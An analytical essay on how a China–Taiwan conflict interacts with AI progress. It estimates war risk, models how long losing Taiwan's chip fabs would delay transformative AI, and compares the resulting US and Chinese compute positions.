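Taiwan's chip industry can't be the main reason China hasn't invaded, because China had already gone almost 40 years without invading when TSMC was founded. Still, Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a war would reduce China's output by 16.7% and America's by 6.7% in the first year, and that a blockade would reduce China's by 8.9%. Chips account for a large part of these losses, but lost trade and sanctions would hurt China even if it no longer needed TSMC.

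Thompson thinks export controls have weakened the chip part of this deterrent. In 2020, when the US government cut Huawei off from TSMC, he warned that China would lose less from TSMC's destruction if it no longer had access to the company. Since then Chinese companies have learned to manage with SMIC's chips, while American AI companies have come to depend on Taiwan almost completely. He adds that Taiwan's older chips might be even harder for Americans to replace, because Intel stopped making most of them long ago.

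### Whether AI makes Taiwan a target

In Stratechery this January, Thompson made a stronger version of the argument, that AI gives China a reason to attack. Waiting has usually favored China, because its military and industry have grown stronger relative to America's every year. But waiting would become dangerous for China if the United States were about to develop AI that gave it a decisive military advantage. America's AI depends on factories within range of Chinese missiles, a weakness that its early monopoly on nuclear weapons didn't have. Thompson argued that China's best strategy in that case would be to take TSMC "off of the board."

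In *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025) don't expect the United States to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. After that, China would gain less by cutting off the supply, so it has an incentive to act earlier. The years before 2030 are also politically tense, with a Chinese party congress in late 2027 that may be Xi's last as leader, and elections in Taiwan and the United States in 2028.

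Even if the packaging plants in Arizona open on time, companies might make only 15–25% of AI accelerators without Taiwan in 2030. The deadline is therefore less strict than it sounds, because a Chinese leader who wanted to stop production of the rest could still do so well into the 2030s.

Cutting off Taiwan would not quickly put China ahead either. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, a difference of some 12.4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Huawei shipped about 630,000 that year. If its shipments doubled every year and the United States got no new chips at all, China would still need more than three years to close the gap. Doubling would also be hard, because many of Huawei's 2025 chips contained dies from TSMC. The main benefit to China would be that the gap stopped growing. That could matter a lot to a government that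 otherwise expected to lose the race, but less than overtaking the United States would.

Taking Taiwan would also do serious harm to China. At a congressional hearing in September 2025, the economist Samuel Hammond predicted that a takeover would set off a "global depression." Defense One's *How the rapid pace of AI connects to China's threats toward Taiwan* concluded that Beijing might accept a depression if China came out of it far stronger. This seems doubtful while youth unemployment is high and the property market is in trouble, and if the invasion failed, China would have the depression without the gains. Beijing can also put pressure on Washington in ways that harm China less, as it showed with rare earths in 2025.

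The argument also requires Chinese leaders to believe that decisive AI is close. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, who take the danger seriously, doubt that Chinese leaders believed this in August 2025. China was putting more effort into practical uses of AI, such as robotics, than into human-level AI. They also stress that Taiwan's status is mainly a political question for Beijing. But the leaders' beliefs are hard to observe from outside, and rapid progress in American laboratories could change them.

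To restore the shield, Thompson would have the US sell China Nvidia's best chips and let Huawei use TSMC again, while banning sales of chipmaking tools to China. His plan would give China much more compute in exchange for a lower risk of war. It also needs China's cooperation, and Beijing has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to avoid this kind of dependence, so Washington may not be able to restore the shield on its own.

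AI probably raises the risk a little for now. Suppose the risk is 4% a year while Chinese leaders doubt that decisive AI is near, and 8% once they believe it. If there is a one-in-five chance that they believe it in a given year, the average risk is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%

The extra risk would be highest just before transformative AI is built, when China could see it coming and developers would most need new chips.

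### War for other reasons

Most of the risk has nothing to do with AI. A Taiwanese election, a collision at sea or Xi's wish to unify China and Taiwan in his lifetime could start a war while Chinese leaders still saw AI as an ordinary technology. The longer transformative AI takes, the more likely it is that a war comes first. The table assumes that the yearly risk stays constant.

| Transformative AI arrives at the end of | Chance of a conflict first, at 2% a year | At 4% | At 7% |
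|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4% | 8% | 14% |
| 2031 | 10% | 18% | 30% |
| 2036 | 18% | 34% | 52% |

AI forecasts mostly leave out the possibility of a conflict over Taiwan. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* points out that the overall forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, don't mention one. In *AI 2027*, China considers an invasion or blockade only because the United States has more compute. In another scenario, China blockades Taiwan in 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The post accepts that forecasters who expected AI to take off around 2027 could reasonably ignore a war over Taiwan that started for reasons unrelated to AI. Some of them now expect superintelligence in the 2030s, which leaves more time for a war to come first.

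Forecasters can reasonably assume that there will be no war over Taiwan, as long as they state that assumption. If a forecaster's median estimate for transformative AI is 2031, adding an 18% chance of a conflict would move it only slightly, because a conflict would still be unlikely. The late end of the forecast would move more, because a long chip shortage could delay transformative AI by years.

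A war could in principle speed up AI instead, if increased government spending on military research outweighed the loss of chips. In December 2025, the few traders on the Manifold question *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* put the chance at 18%.

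## How far the loss of Taiwan's fabs would delay transformative AI

If a war destroyed Taiwan's fabs, AI developers would lose most of their supply of new chips but keep the chips they already had. The delay to transformative AI would depend on what they could do with those chips and how soon factories elsewhere could replace the lost production.

### What would be left

Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year, which suggests a stock of about 50 million at the end of 2026.

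Compute in use would keep rising for a few months after the last shipment, because chips take one or two quarters to go from sale to operation. Companies would also get more use out of old chips. Epoch AI finds that about four years after launch, a generation of Nvidia chips usually accounts for less than half of the total computing power of the Nvidia chips sold. Its share shrinks because Nvidia sells so many newer and faster chips, so in a shortage the old ones would keep their value.

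Some advanced fabs would survive too. TSMC's first Arizona fab makes perhaps 25,000 wafers a month on a 4 nm process that suits Nvidia's B200. In 2025 the industry got about 34 H100-equivalents out of each advanced wafer it used for AI. If the Arizona fab made nothing but AI dies, it could therefore supply the logic for

25,000 × 12 × 34 ≈ 10 million H100-equivalents a year

or about a third of what the world added in 2026.

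Fabs in other countries could also give AI chips priority over phone and laptop chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in an essay arguing that transformative AI is very unlikely before 2043, estimated that Nvidia used only about 0.5% of the world's leading-edge wafers around 2022. In theory, its share could have grown a hundredfold by taking wafers from other products. Most of that potential for growth has now been used. If AI uses nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output, as SemiAnalysis estimated for 2026, it needs about 100,000 of those wafers a month. Advanced fabs outside Taiwan make about 95,000 a month in total, for all customers. If AI companies got half of these, and each wafer yielded half as many good chips as at TSMC, they would have about a quarter of their former supply.

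### What would hold production back

At first they would get much less than a quarter, because most of the packaging capacity is in Taiwan too. The packagers elsewhere, mainly Amkor and Intel, might package a tenth of the old volume. New packaging lines take one or two years, so for about the first year Arizona would make more AI dies than anyone could turn into accelerators.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM), now the scarcest component, would probably become plentiful, because South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of it and there would be few processors to attach it to. SK Hynix's newest HBM stacks would be an exception because TSMC makes their bottom die. This assumes that South Korea stays out of the war and its ports stay open. Fabs in other countries also buy some of their materials and parts from Taiwan, and a missing chemical could stop production there.

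Using Samsung's or Intel's wafers would require new versions of the chips. The times below are rough estimates for a company in a hurry.

| Step | Time | What could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt the circuits to the other foundry's design rules | 6–9 months | A version prepared in peacetime |
| Make the masks and the first wafers | 5–6 months | Very little |
| Find and fix errors in the first chips | 3–6 months | Testing several versions at once |
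| Raise the yield of a large die | 6–12 months | Smaller dies, or selling dies with faulty blocks switched off |

The first three steps take 14 to 21 months, and engineers would do the last one while the foundry was already shipping chips. Before starting, the AI companies would have to outbid the foundry's existing customers or wait for those customers' contracts to run out. Tesla, which already uses both Samsung and TSMC, would have an advantage.

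Nvidia's A40, the data-center card with a Samsung-made gaming die, could also serve as a stopgap, as it needs neither CoWoS nor HBM. It does about 15% as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 and exchanges data with other cards much more slowly, so it would be a poor choice for training a frontier model. But it could run smaller models, freeing better chips for training.

### A model of the delay

Suppose that the world's stock of AI compute triples every year, as it did in 2025, and call the present stock 1. New chips then arrive at a rate of ln 3, or 1.10 a year. After the loss of Taiwan, the supply falls to 10% of that rate for three years, which adds

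3 × 0.11 = 0.33

to the stock. Production then returns to its old level and grows as before. After another u years the stock is

0.33 + 3^u

and it reaches 10 when 3^u is 9.67, which takes 2.07 years. A tenfold stock therefore takes 5.1 years, compared with 2.1 years on the old trend, a delay of about three years.

Better algorithms would make up for some of this. Effective compute is the stock multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since the start. If algorithms improve threefold a year and need no new hardware, effective compute on the old trend reaches 100 after 2.1 years, with a tenfold gain from chips and another tenfold gain from algorithms. After the loss of Taiwan, it is

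1.33 × 27 ≈ 36

at the end of the three years and reaches 100 about six months later. The delay is now only 1.4 years.

A threefold rate may now be too high, because the computing power of newly sold chips grows only about 2.5-fold a year and Epoch AI sees weak signs of a further slowdown. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the delay is still 3.0 years for chips alone and 1.3 years with the help of algorithms. At 2.3-fold, Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia's chips since 2019, the delay with the help of algorithms is 1.2 years.

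The size of the loss matters surprisingly little. If half of the old supply survived instead of a tenth, a tenfold stock would still come 2.8 years late, because most of that stock consists of chips that nobody would have made until production had grown well past its present level. Three years without growth therefore cost nearly three years, even if fabs keep running at a reduced rate. For distant goals, the delay with independent algorithms is roughly

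delay = D × ln g / (ln g + ln a)

where D is the number of years before supply recovers, g is the yearly growth of the stock and a is the yearly improvement in algorithms. With 2.5-fold growth in the stock and threefold progress in algorithms, chips account for 45% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale, so each year without normal supply costs a little over five months.

If the fabs are destroyed, D could plausibly be three years. The projects already under way outside Taiwan would make about 315,000 advanced wafers a month in 2030, roughly three times what AI uses now. If governments gave AI priority, its wafer supply could return to the 2026 level by the end of 2029. With so many fabs gone, it would be harder for production to grow 2.5-fold a year after that. If it grew only 1.8-fold a year, the delay in reaching a tenfold stock would be 3.7 years. But Nvidia and Google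 would keep improving their chip designs during the gap. If each new wafer provided twice as much computing power as the last ones before the war, the three-year delay would shrink by about eight months.

### Whether algorithms can improve without new chips

The delay more than doubles if algorithms stop improving when the chips stop coming, which could happen because researchers need compute for their experiments.

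Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, take the view that compute is the main constraint. They use a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half of the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. In their model, it depends on training compute C multiplied by the quality of algorithms A, and algorithms improve according to

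dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is the compute available for experiments. A positive β means that each further percentage gain is harder to find. In the long run, the growth rate of A is then λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute grows half as fast, so does the logarithm of the time horizon.

They applied this to OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder tasks because more of the progress they require comes after growth has slowed.

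The evidence for the model is incomplete. Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members use the same algorithms. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with training compute over about four orders of magnitude, though it leveled off slightly at the top. This supports the link between training compute and ability, but it doesn't test whether finding better algorithms requires more compute. Compute grew while algorithms improved, so the historical trend can't separate their effects either. When the researchers added human labor to the model, halving the growth of compute still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%.

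*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the METR paper that introduced the measure, predicts a milder effect, with limits on compute slowing progress somewhat and more investment in algorithms making up for part of the loss.

The long-run rule in Whitfill and colleagues would exaggerate the effect of a sudden stop. With supply at 10%, the stock of chips grows only 27% in three years, so the rule implies that algorithms hardly improve. But researchers with a fixed number of chips can still run experiments. If β is 1 in the equation above, a fixed amount of experimental compute adds a fixed amount to A each year instead of a fixed percentage. If A had been tripling every year, it would rise from 1 to about 2.1 after one year, 3.2 after two and 4.3 after three, or 4.8 with the few new chips included. On the old trend, it would have reached 27 after three years.

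The table shows how much later developers would reach the effective compute they would have had 2.5 years after the shock on the old trend, when their stock would have grown tenfold. On that trend, the stock grows 2.5-fold a year. The shock cuts new supply to 10%.

| Years before supply recovers | Algorithms improve threefold a year regardless | Algorithms improve through experiments on the available chips | Algorithms improve only as compute grows |
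|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 (20 months) | 0.7 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 3 | 1.3 years | 2.8 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 | 1.8 years | 4.7 years | 4.9 years |
| 15 | 1.8 years | 13.6 years | 14.8 years |

The middle column is close to the last one. Algorithms improve nearly fivefold over three years, but developers would normally have made that gain in less than a year and a half.

The estimates in the first column become hard to believe for long interruptions, because algorithms would have to become more than 100 times as efficient in just over four years, with hardly any new chips to test them on. Even the rate of progress in normal times is uncertain. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, but their 95% confidence interval runs from about twofold to 37-fold.

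AI could make the first column more realistic. If AI systems can do researchers' work, they might quickly find better algorithms using existing chips. This is often called a software-only singularity, and Whitfill and colleagues rule it out by assumption. Developers are using more AI in research. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. But the agents also run on chips, so in a shortage they would compete for chips with the experiments they were meant to speed up.

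Epoch AI's figures for running trained models are similarly ambiguous. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute became about 1.8 times as useful for agents. Some of that gain probably came from newer chips with faster memory, and gains of that kind would stop if the supply of new chips did.

### The published estimates

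Estimates of how long the damage would last range from less than two years to 15, partly because they measure different things. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites sources for both ends of that range. The low estimate is that other companies would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC. The high estimate is that global microprocessor production would fall to "early 2000s levels for perhaps 15 years."

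Twenty months is a reasonable estimate of how long it would take to replace TSMC's technology. Moving a chip to another foundry takes about that long, and Samsung's and Intel's processes are close enough to TSMC's for most AI work. But even a rival with an equally good process could make only as many chips as its own fabs allow. C.C. Wei's estimate of three to five years to build and fill a new fab is a better guide to when production volume would recover.

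The 15-year estimate assumes much greater losses. Samsung and Intel already make chips many generations ahead of those of the early 2000s, so they would have to lose most of their production too, perhaps because they couldn't replace supplies from Taiwan. TSMC's knowledge would also have to disappear with its engineers. That was easier to imagine until late 2024, because TSMC had no advanced fab in production abroad. Its Arizona fab has since shown that a trained workforce in another country can run a recent TSMC process. A wider war that damaged South Korea and Japan could still cause losses on something like this scale.

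Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect AI developers' supply from TSMC to fall drastically for many years, even if China takes Taiwan quickly and with little fighting. The fabs would lose foreign supplies, and toolmakers might shut them down by remotely disabling the software in their machines. Whatever the fabs still produced could go to Chinese buyers. Production would move to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's foreign fabs, but these would have no free capacity, and AI companies would have to outbid Apple.

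The two authors gave a 75% chance that a severe war would push transformative AI past 2042. That figure depends on when they expected transformative AI as well as on the length of the delay. They thought that if it came before 2043, it would most likely come in the last five years, so even a short delay could make it miss the date. If it were equally likely to arrive at any time in those five years, a delay of d years would push it past 2042 with probability d/5. A 75% chance then implies a delay of 3.75 years, somewhat more than the three-year row of the table. Their figure also covers global nuclear war, which would do far more harm than the loss of the fabs.

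Samsung's low volume would limit its ability to replace TSMC more than its older technology would. It makes only about a tenth as many advanced wafers as TSMC does in Taiwan, whereas being one node behind delays AI by only three to five months. A common objection is that Samsung was only about one generation behind TSMC in 2023 and had recently made gaming chips for Nvidia. That answers the claim that AI can't advance without TSMC, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did not make. If AI companies give Samsung more orders in peacetime, they would have working designs at a second foundry, which would save a year or more, but those orders could also fill its fabs.

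### How close transformative AI is when the war starts

A shortage of new chips matters less if developers already have nearly enough to build transformative AI. The next table assumes that the supply of new chips stays at 10% of its prewar level for three years, and varies how far away transformative AI was when the war began.

| Time left on the old trend | Delay if algorithms improve regardless | If they improve through experiments | If they improve only as compute grows |
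|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 2.8 years |
| 1 year | 0.7 years | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 2 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 years | 1.4 years | 3.0 years | 3.0 years |

In the middle column, the delay triples if the war comes a year before the goal instead of six months before it. Developers with six months left can finish on the chips they have, but with a year left they fall just short and have to wait for production to recover.

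A developer close to building transformative AI could also stop most of its other work to free compute for training. In one version of their model, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training uses only a tenth of a laboratory's research compute and experiments use the rest. A laboratory that knew which model it wanted to train could put all its research compute into one run, increasing training compute tenfold without buying more chips. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that increase would normally take 1.4 years. The laboratory could do this only once, and it would learn little about new methods during that run.

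A war that shut down Taiwan's fabs could also delay AI's effect on the economy, even if it came just after transformative AI was built. A company might have trained a model that could do most office work but lack the chips to run enough copies of it.

### Whether governments would pool the remaining chips

The estimates so far consider the world's total compute, but a single company or government builds each frontier model. Epoch AI points out that the leading laboratories don't use much of the world's AI compute, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have been increasing their compute faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. A leading laboratory can therefore keep increasing its compute for a while by taking chips from others, even if the world's total stops growing.

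Suppose that one laboratory has a tenth of the world's compute, and that during the three-year gap its share rises to 40%. Its compute grows by a factor of

1.27 × 4 ≈ 5

compared with about 16 if it had kept its share of a stock growing 2.5-fold a year. The fivefold increase is what it would normally have had after 1.8 years, so pooling would recover more than half of the lost three years for that laboratory.

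An AI developer could pool compute by outbidding other users, but a government could do it faster. The US government would need a deal with only the five American companies that own most of the world's AI compute. Those companies and their customers would resist, because by then many businesses might depend on AI services that run on the same chips. The military would also want some of the compute. Combining it would be difficult too, since software written for Nvidia's GPUs does not run efficiently on Google's TPUs, and training a single model across distant data centers requires very fast connections. A 2.5-fold gain from pooling, equal to about one year of normal growth, seems more realistic than a fourfold one.

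A reasonable estimate is that the destruction of Taiwan's fabs in the next few years would delay transformative AI by about two years, with a range from six months to four years. The central estimate is lower than the 2.8 years in the first table because developers would pool some chips and keep improving their designs. A blockade that stopped the fabs without damaging them would cause a much shorter delay, of about five to 12 months if supply recovered after a year, including the time to restart production.

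### Whether the United States or China would gain

Both countries would have fewer new chips, but the United States would lose more. It received perhaps 20 million H100-equivalents in 2026, so a 90% cut would leave it about 2 million. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that Chinese chipmakers would be less affected unless someone bombed their fabs. But China would lose the foreign chips it still gets, because the United States would almost certainly stop licensed sales and act harder against smuggling. Epoch AI's analysis of trade data suggests that smugglers brought more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025.

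The United States already has far more AI computing power than China. If both countries have kept their shares of the world's compute, the American lead has grown to about 31 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has the computing capacity of about 100,000 H100s, or 7% of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If China made the equivalent of 1 million H100s in the first year of the war, which is generous given its shortage of memory, and doubled its output every year while American supply stayed at 2 million a year, it would catch up in a little over five years. It would take about four years if its output tripled every year, and about three if it grew fivefold. Arizona's fabs and packaging plants should be well into their expansion by then, so the United States would probably stay ahead if Chinese output grew at the slower rates.

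One forum post reaches a result much more favorable to China. *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) simulates a race between the two fictional companies in the *AI 2027* scenario. The American company starts in May 2025 with nine times as much compute as its Chinese rival, but its compute grows 3.4-fold a year while the Chinese company's grows fivefold, so they would draw level in January 2031 even without a war. If Taiwan's fabs were lost in November 2026, the two would have done the same total amount of computing by late 2028, even if the American company took over its competitors' chips and got 2.5 times as much compute.

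The post says that both countries would have to rely on domestic chips, but its code reduces only the American company's supply. The Chinese company's production keeps growing fivefold a year, as if it didn't depend on foreign chips or tools. At a more realistic growth rate, China would need several more years. In another version of the simulation, progress grows only with the square root of compute, so a shortage slows it less and the United States keeps its lead. But if China steals an advanced American model, that lead shrinks to between three and eight months, depending on when the war starts, so stealing software could help China more than anything it did to the chip supply.

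Analysts disagree partly because some compare existing stocks of chips and others compare new production. In a short war, who is ahead depends on existing stocks, which favor the United States. If Taiwan's production stayed offline for five years or more, Chinese fabs would matter more, especially if China had its own EUV machines by the mid-2030s. A settlement that loosened American export controls could also change the balance.

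The war could also spread to American and Chinese fabs. If China disabled American fabs with a cyberattack, the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese ones, leaving neither country with many new chips. The larger American stock of existing chips would then be a lasting advantage, as long as the data centers survived.
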